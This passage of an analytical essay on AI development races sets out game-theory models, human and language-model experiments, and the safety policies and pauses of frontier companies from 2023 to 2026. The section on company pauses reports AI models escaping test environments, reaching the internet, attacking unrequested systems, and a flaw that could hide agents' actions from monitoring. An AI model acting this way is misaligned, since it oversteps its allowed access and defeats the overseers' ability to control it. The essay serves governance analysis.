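If the rival deploys first, the player wins nothing but still suffers if AGI goes wrong:

−(1 − q)D.

The advantage of deploying first is the difference between the two, qV − k. The loss from ruin cancels out because the player would suffer it either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose V is 10, q is 50 per cent, k is 1 and D is 100. Deploying first is then worth −46 to the player, and letting the rival go first is worth −50, so the player deploys, although it would get 0 if nobody did. If ruin were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −496 and −500, and deploying first would still be better by 4.

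Tan calls the range of values of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example with D at 100, it runs from 2, above which deploying first beats letting the rival do so, to 102, above which deployment has a positive expected value. With D at 1,000, it runs from 2 to 1,002. A larger catastrophe therefore doesn't make players more careful, but widens the range in which they deploy when careful players would wait.

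Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a first strike survives if its enemy also refrains, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait. In the AGI model, waiting offers no such protection. Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that raises everyone's estimate of D, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on who bears the costs or shares the winnings. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard from 1 to 3 per cent a year would make pacing possible where it had been impossible.

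### Whether one side's restraint lowers the danger

The results differ mainly because the papers make different assumptions about what happens to the risk when one player holds back. Tan assumes that the risk does not change, since the rival will deploy at the same moment with the same chance of success. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a leader lowers the risk by slowing down, and that its rival may then slow down too.

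Tan's result is sensitive to this assumption. Suppose that holding back gives the player's rival slightly more time for safety research, so the system it deploys has a 51 per cent chance of working instead of 50. The table adds this case to the example.

| Cost of ruin | Player deploys first | Rival deploys first, equally safe | Rival deploys first, slightly safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −46 | −50 | −49 |
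| 1,000 | −496 | −500 | −490 |

When the loss from ruin is 100, deploying first is still better. When the loss is 1,000, holding back is better, because one percentage point of extra safety is worth 10 and the advantage of going first is worth only 4. So if holding back lowers the danger at all, a large enough loss deters players from deploying first. Tan does assume that more research time makes AGI safer, but compares the two players at the same date, so holding back never gives anyone more time.

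The same arithmetic can also speed up the race when a player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of success. If D, the loss from ruin, is 1,000, and the player thinks its own system has a 51 per cent chance of working and its rival's has a 50 per cent chance, the premium is 10. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the harder it races. Every developer can have this reason to race if each believes it is the most careful, even though they cannot all be right.

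Greedy companies may behave much as Tan predicts, but for a different reason. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its situation is closer to the first row of the table, where a small gain in safety does not justify coming second. A government that counts its citizens' deaths as losses is closer to the second row.

The model by Abraham and colleagues falls between the two. It assumes that someone is certain to build AGI, but a country that does not rush would build a less dangerous kind, so restraint can still reduce the risk. The country that comes second also benefits, because it can adopt the technology later. These assumptions help explain why cooperation becomes more stable in their model when the risk looks high.

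Tan accepts that result for the period before a race begins, but argues that the cancellation effect dominates once the rival is already accelerating. However, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can slow down even when they are already racing, as long as each can see the other's progress and respond. The value of holding back therefore depends on whether the rival would respond, even after a race has begun. Tan is right that holding back achieves nothing if the rival would deploy at the same time whatever anyone else did.

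*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds the possibility of sabotage. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but both sides sabotage each other. The competition becomes more unstable when Root adds powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or pre-emptive strikes. Askell and colleagues expected repeated interaction to help, so its effect seems to depend on what rivals can do to each other between rounds. Cooperation can become possible once Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Shared danger can therefore restrain states in this model too, though the pressures against cooperation are strong.

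*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a related argument about states that put their own survival first. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would raise the risk of a great-power war as well as the risk of losing control of the AI. The paper concludes that the states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. This gives them a reason to want an agreement, but they would still need to trust each other to keep it.

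### How much danger the rivalry adds

In Gan's model, each of three laboratories adds its own hazard, so one that slows down removes some of the danger even if its rivals carry on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates danger. If two firms are equally capable and one slows down, the danger falls only if the other slows down too. Gan's model is the better description if AI disasters are more like separate accidents that any laboratory could cause, while Fudenberg and Koh's is better if they are more like a threshold that endangers everyone once the first firm crosses it.

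In Gan's model, each laboratory keeps its level of research constant, so the laboratories cannot respond to each other from month to month. The common rule described earlier, which lengthens the final stage of development from 18 months to 69, lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 6 per cent. The risk falls to 4.1 per cent only if every laboratory also raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 per cent to 25 per cent.

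The difference comes from how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard for a laboratory to accept it. Delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard over the whole period, because safety research gets further before the most dangerous systems arrive. Without safety research, slowing down in this model would only prolong the exposure. Under a common rule, a month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, just enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing laboratory needs a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much.

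Two factors raise the requirement. First, each laboratory counts only its own third of the benefit from its delay, because the other two share the safety it creates. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it triples the requirement to 0.0075. Second, the contest for the commercial prize adds the remaining 0.075. In the model, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all are level, so every month of delay lowers a laboratory's chance of winning.

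The table shows what happens when one or both forces are missing. The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share in the same row.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

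Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 per cent. The average is the 65 per cent mentioned earlier. The order matters because the two effects multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize. When the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, so the hazard externality is the larger cause on average.

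If one laboratory alone adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is only 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories. The reduction would still be very valuable to the public, but a greedy laboratory would not adopt that pace.

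Gan's payoff formula shows why. If a laboratory that survives without the prize is worth 1, each gets about 0.48 when all three race and about 1.59 when all three follow the common rule. A laboratory that follows the rule alone gets about 0.38, since it has almost no chance of winning the prize. One that races while the other two follow the rule gets about 2.24. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which all would gain greatly from the rule but each would gain even more by breaking it alone. A voluntary promise would therefore fail in this model, and rules that cover only safety checks, like the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, would not remove the incentive to speed up.

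The calculation assumes that the other laboratories do not react when one cheats. If they could quickly detect the cheating and speed up in response, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the cheating laboratory would gain less, and the laboratories might be able to keep to the rule without an enforcer. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the result.

Ideal open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, is an exception because it removes both the contest and the hazard externality without a binding limit on speed. Each laboratory's research would speed up all three laboratories together, so each would have to weigh all the danger it added against its own gain. Gan leaves out that published findings would also reach foreign competitors.

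These numbers are all illustrations based on the AI Futures Project's worked example and Gan's own assumptions. If speed mattered only half as much for winning the prize as in Gan's main case, the laboratories would use about 8 per cent of their computing power for research and the risk would be 49 per cent. If it mattered twice as much, they would use as much as the model allows and the risk would be 81 per cent.

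In the example, laboratories settle at half their computing power, but no reward for speed would lead them to do so if the final stage takes less than about 13 months at full speed or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent. If the stage takes only nine months, a laboratory whose rivals use half their computing power would do better by racing as fast as possible or by almost stopping. In the cases that Gan reports, a common rule is always safer than racing, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

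## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

In the models so far, developers work out their best choice in advance. But real people often copy what has worked for others or react to what a rival has just done. Simulated races can test how people behave, and the main experiments use a game from a theory about copying.

### Developers who copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of rounds. In each round, a developer works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs extra, and unsafe work is s times as fast. The developers share a small income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A developer that works unsafely throughout runs a risk, p, of losing everything, and one that does so half the time runs half that risk.

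A population of 100 simulated developers plays this race in pairs. Some always work safely, some always work unsafely, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Now and then a developer compares its earnings with another's and tends to adopt the more profitable strategy.

Whether unsafe work spreads depends on how far away the prize is. In a short race the prize matters much more than the income. Count the full prize as 1 for a safe developer and as s for an unsafe one, which gets it in fewer rounds. Two safe developers then get 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones get s(1 − p)/2 each. If they meet, the unsafe developer gets s(1 − p) and the safe one gets nothing. Everyone is better off with safe work when

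p > 1 − 1/s.

But safe work spreads only if it earns more in total against the two kinds of rival, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Below 33 per cent, unsafe work spreads and all the developers earn more from it. Above 78 per cent, safe work spreads without any rules. In between, unsafe work spreads even though all the developers would earn more by working safely, and this is the only zone where curbing unsafe work helps them. With more than two developers in each race, the middle zone grows and the upper one disappears, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins.

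In a long race the problem is reversed, because the income matters more than the prize and developers who copy their rivals limit what an unsafe one can gain. With the paper's payoffs, no monitoring and a very distant prize, unsafe work earns all developers more when p is below 50 per cent, but the copiers tend to displace unsafe developers when p is above 25 per cent. Han and colleagues conclude that between such thresholds policy should encourage more risk-taking. This advice is based only on the developers' earnings, so it does not apply to a technology that could kill people who had no part in the race.

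Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that the races expected to end soonest are the most important to regulate. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that penalties for all unsafe work would also hold back useful low-risk work, and that penalties tied to a voluntary safety commitment avoid this problem. In an unregulated race, there is nobody to impose either kind of penalty.

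The amount of unsafe work also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find much less of it when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. However, the simulated populations have at least 100 members, while only a handful of companies lead the AI race. A race to superintelligence might also happen only once, which would leave developers no earlier races to learn from.

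### The incentives in a nine-round race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, turns this model into a game for two people. It uses the same points and prize as the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt described earlier. Each round, safe work moves a player forward one step and unsafe work one and a half. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

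Only a player who wins or ties the race can suffer a setback, in which case they lose all their points from the race. The risk of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe work, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A player who loses the race keeps the points from each round, however often they chose unsafe work.

The table applies these rules to a race that lasts nine rounds, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent.

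| Choices | Points without a setback | Chance of a setback | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 0% | 59 |
| One unsafe step against a rival who is always safe | 110.4 | 10% | 99 |
| One unsafe step by each player | 60 | 10% | 54 |
| Both always unsafe | 68 | 90% | 7 |
| One safe step against a rival who is always unsafe | 16.6 | 0% | 17 |

A player who takes a single unsafe step against a safe rival wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent. This raises the player's expected points from 59 to 99 and leaves the rival with fewer than 9. If both players take an unsafe step, they tie again and are worse off than before, and each can then gain by taking one more unsafe step than the other. If both keep adding unsafe steps until they can add no more, each can expect about 7 points.

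Copying can prevent this. Suppose one player opens with an unsafe step, and each then copies the other's last move. They take turns being unsafe, and after nine rounds the first player is half a step ahead with a 50 per cent risk. This outcome is worth 57 points, slightly less than the 59 from safe play throughout. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the same opening is worth 76 points, so the threat of being copied no longer deters it.

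This is why the evolutionary model predicts a sudden change in behaviour. When its simulated players strongly favour successful strategies, they choose unsafe work 99 per cent of the time if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time if it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time if it is 90 per cent.

### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Each participant acted as a company and could see both players' past moves, progress and risk.

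Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a separate gambling task, to affect how often they chose unsafe work. Instead, participants chose unsafe work 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and their gambling choices did not predict how they played.

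The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, in which people chose unsafe work 64 per cent of the time. That rate differs from the rates in the other two versions by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference is small given how much the risk changed. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the researchers ran this version at a different time and with a different mix of people. About 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent version.

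People therefore departed from the evolutionary model's predictions at both extremes. More than a third of their choices were safe at 10 per cent, where both players would earn more by racing, and more than half were unsafe at 90 per cent, where racing ruins them. The model came closest to these averages when its players gave little weight to success and often changed strategy at random, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

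### The rival's last move and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The table shows results from their fullest analysis. A positive coefficient means unsafe choices were more likely. The last column converts each coefficient into a change in the odds of an unsafe choice, with a 95 per cent range calculated from the standard error.

| Difference between decisions | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of an unsafe choice multiplied by |
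|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe, own was safe | 0.607 (0.192) | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.7) |
| One step further ahead, both last moves safe | −0.296 (0.149) | 0.74 (0.56 to 1.00) |
| Own last move was unsafe, rival's was safe | −0.193 (0.192) | 0.82 (0.57 to 1.20) |
| Own first move was unsafe | 0.217 (0.116) | 1.2 (0.99 to 1.6) |
| Maximum risk of 90 per cent instead of 10 | −0.191 (0.155) | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.12) |

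The rival's last move has the clearest effect. A player who would otherwise have an even chance of choosing unsafe work has about a 65 per cent chance of doing so after the rival makes an unsafe move. This fits many earlier experiments in which people playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas reciprocated both cooperation and betrayal.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers had preregistered a type of analysis that gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (standard error 0.148) and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. This may understate the effect, since players who copy each other will end up with similar levels of unsafe play. But the larger figure may partly reflect other differences between pairs.

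The evidence on falling behind is weaker, even though the paper's title emphasises it. The effect is barely significant in the table, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. It also applies mainly when both players have just played safely. Based on the summed coefficients, players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another when they were ahead. In a simpler analysis that averages over all these situations, being ahead makes almost no difference.

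Unsafe play moves people ahead, so the leader is often someone who was willing to take risks from the start. This can hide any tendency of leaders to become more careful. Domingos and Han warn that these results are associations and do not isolate causes. Each analysis in their main table explains only a small part of the variation in people's choices.

For a real race, the more reliable finding is that restraint depends on what a rival does. This supports models in which developers can respond to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's. It also means that one company's unsafe move can lead its rival to make one too, even if the first move was a mistake or the rival only thought it happened.

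### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the game. Each played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. The table compares people with the five models for which the paper gives full results at each level of risk. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
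|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, made unsafe choices 22 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively, over the first five rounds. Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe work when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest. This is close to the best policy for the two players together, but Opus 5 was playing against a copy of itself. It might not show the same restraint against a model that reasons differently, such as one of the Gemini models.

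The best predictor of a person's next choice was their rival's last move. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, though it was much more cautious overall. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next choice. People also varied more than any single model did. When Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while almost every race by the two Claude models fitted one of just two of them.

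Instructions affected the models' choices much more than the risk in the game did. Pham and colleagues told some models to act for a company whose executive had a particular attitude to risk. Moving from the most cautious of six descriptions to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI systems make development decisions, the systems' caution may therefore depend mostly on the companies' instructions, and a greedy developer could ask for very little caution.

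Pham and colleagues also tested two small OpenAI models in races with three, four and five players.

| Share of unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model took steadily more risks as the number of rivals grew, although Han and colleagues' theory might suggest that they would. The test is weak because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, choosing unsafe work 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. When its instructions described a more daring executive, it took more risks in the lead than in last place, probably because players who had already taken more risks were more often ahead.

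A model can also choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small, older model that was not one of the seven. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 per cent of the time. Its choices also depended on the story around the game. It never chose unsafe work when the story was about a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time in other stories with the same rules. The seven main models may understand the game much better, but they did not take this test.

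### Private setbacks and shared catastrophes

In all these experiments, a setback harms only the player who took the risk. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a follow-up to Han and colleagues' model, defends this assumption by arguing that the danger in a race for a particular AI application falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. That may be true of a faulty product, but a catastrophe would harm many people besides the developer and its users.

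The incentives in the nine-round race would change if a setback to the leader wiped out both players' points. One unsafe step against a safe rival would still be worth 99 points, because a greedy player ignores the rival's loss. But a player who fell half a step behind an always-unsafe rival could expect fewer than 2 points instead of 17, and would do better to keep level and expect 7. Shared danger would therefore remove a reason to fall back without weakening the temptation to go first, much as in Tan's model. Real people might be more careful if their choices could hurt someone else, but these experiments did not give them such choices.

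The experiments also had no version without a rival. Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but they kept that pressure the same throughout and varied only the risk. Their results therefore cannot show how many of the unsafe choices people would have made without competition, just for the extra points.

The stakes were also small. A hundred points were worth £2, so the first unsafe step in the nine-round example gained a player about 80 pence on average. The players were anonymous, could not negotiate, and saw exactly how far the other had got, whereas real companies can talk to each other and hide their progress. Experts who role-play AI races can negotiate and keep secrets, but they don't face real losses either.

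## How the leading companies have behaved, 2023 to 2026

The companies racing to build advanced AI have far more to lose than the players in these experiments, and they announce some of their most important decisions. A greedy developer would lower its safeguards when a rival did, and would slow down alone only if it had little to lose or was protecting its own profits. OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors in their safety policies, as a greedy developer would, but in 2026 both also paused some of their main work. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have customers, investors and lawmakers to persuade.

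### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy on the safeguards that their most capable models need. When OpenAI updated its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would have to confirm beforehand that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and of a separate change that made tests for disinformation voluntary.

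Like Polborn's model, the clause assumes that a developer can sometimes follow a careless rival without adding danger. But a second poorly protected system can fail in its own way, so OpenAI would find it hard to show that lowering its safeguards adds no risk. OpenAI also judges whether it has met its own conditions. The clause might still help, because a rival that expects OpenAI to follow has less to gain from cutting its safeguards first.

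Anthropic began with a stricter promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original September 2023 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

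Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the size of its lead limits how much safety it can maintain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which the company kept when it revised the policy again in July.

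Anthropic's new policy offers more openness in return, through regular risk reports, outside reviewers and a published plan for future safety work. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The ratings group SaferAI nevertheless lowered the policy's score from 2.2 to 1.9, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an unsigned course page from learn-traeai. More information about risks can help outsiders put pressure on a company, but it does not oblige the company to stop.

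Competition may also have shortened the time companies spend testing their models. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI's safety reviews had reportedly become much shorter since it released GPT-4 in 2023. Askell and colleagues predicted that a race would have this effect. But OpenAI was also automating more of its tests, and automated tests can check more in less time. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of its quality, and the reports do not show how much of the change competition caused.

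### What the companies paused

In the second half of 2026, both companies held back work that mattered to their position in the race.

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long | Trigger or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, longer for one large run | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had gained limited internet access |
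| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Better detection of misuse |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI was slowing training and moving resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reported that the slowdown covered both development and releases. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

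OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get onto the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found. The agents had moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October.

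OpenAI said the pause put it at a real disadvantage to its competitors. But both of its pauses followed failures of its own systems, and a developer acting only in its own interest would also stop to repair a system that was escaping its controls. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that the company put other people's safety ahead of its own interests.

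Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way because no incident forced it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, says it will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not ready by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues and postponed the full internal use of another advanced model.

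In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would halve its lead. It would still be ahead, so even a greedy leader could accept such a delay. Anthropic also continued smaller-scale research, which will recover some of the lost time.

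As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that Anthropic delayed something, but notes that the company kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

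### A call to slow down, and the answers

The companies' leaders were also asking for a slower race. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described such an appeal from OpenAI on 9 September. Two days later, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause with rival companies, but noted that agreement would be difficult.

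In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

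Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that some forms of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

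Amodei also said he had not wanted to slow down in 2023 because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, so a pause would have gained little. This challenges one result of Fudenberg and Koh's model, that restraint works best early. They assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed whether or not firms pause. If researchers need capable models to study, an early pause also slows safety research, and the best time to slow down is later. But by then the companies have more to lose by stopping, and more of the danger is already present.

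Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right". Neither man promised in his reply to slow down by any particular amount, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

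Musk then said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model can prevent outsiders from misusing it, but the company can still use it to build the next one. Withholding also hides progress from rivals, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

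Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back Mythos, one of its most capable models, from February to June. If rivals learned about such a model only at its release, their lag in learning about it would be about four months. If all the yearly rates in Fudenberg and Koh's example are multiplied by ten, the longest lag at which restraint can last is between about two and eleven months, depending on the hazard. A four-month lag could therefore be short enough or too long.

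There is little sign that one company's pause led another to pause. OpenAI began its September pause eight days after Amodei's essay, but did so because of an incident of its own. Two days into that pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. These launches show that products kept reaching the market while the leaders were calling for a slower pace. They do not prove that the rivals' research at the time was continuing at full speed, because companies release models well after they begin training them.

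### Fourteen days, and how to check them

In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to control the pace of AI. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work rather than capability work.

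Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days far too short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in Amodei's proposed law, would add up to about 12 to 18 months. Amodei had said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment. The law might therefore provide roughly the time he wanted, but the voluntary wait would not. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep improving capabilities with older models while they waited.

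Hours after the second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would need to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

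The two plans differ mainly over who would enforce the limits. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed evaluators to be able to block training or release. OpenAI's plan depends on an agreement among the companies and specifies no inspector or penalty. Such an agreement could hold if the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, but even then the companies would need to see enough of each other's work to trust one another. OpenAI recognises this difficulty, saying that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same.

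Outside evaluators could provide some of that trust. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October. The next month it reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also examined OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

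The evaluators still see less than the companies promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that neither company has given them full employee-like access, because both want to protect their intellectual property. This complicates any agreement to slow down, because the research a company most wants to keep secret may be what would show whether it was cheating.

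### The rules that already apply

The real race is partly regulated. GovAI notes that company policies such as Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The EU law requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. Under existing liability law, people can also sue a company whose carelessness has harmed them.

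These laws discourage companies from hiding dangers, but they do not limit how fast a company may improve its models, so in that respect the race is still close to unregulated. The laws also lack measures that Amodei has proposed. He wants companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it commercially, and he wants a regulator with the power to ban a model that is too dangerous.

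Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company can write one document for the law and another for its actual decisions. He also doubts that required risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them.

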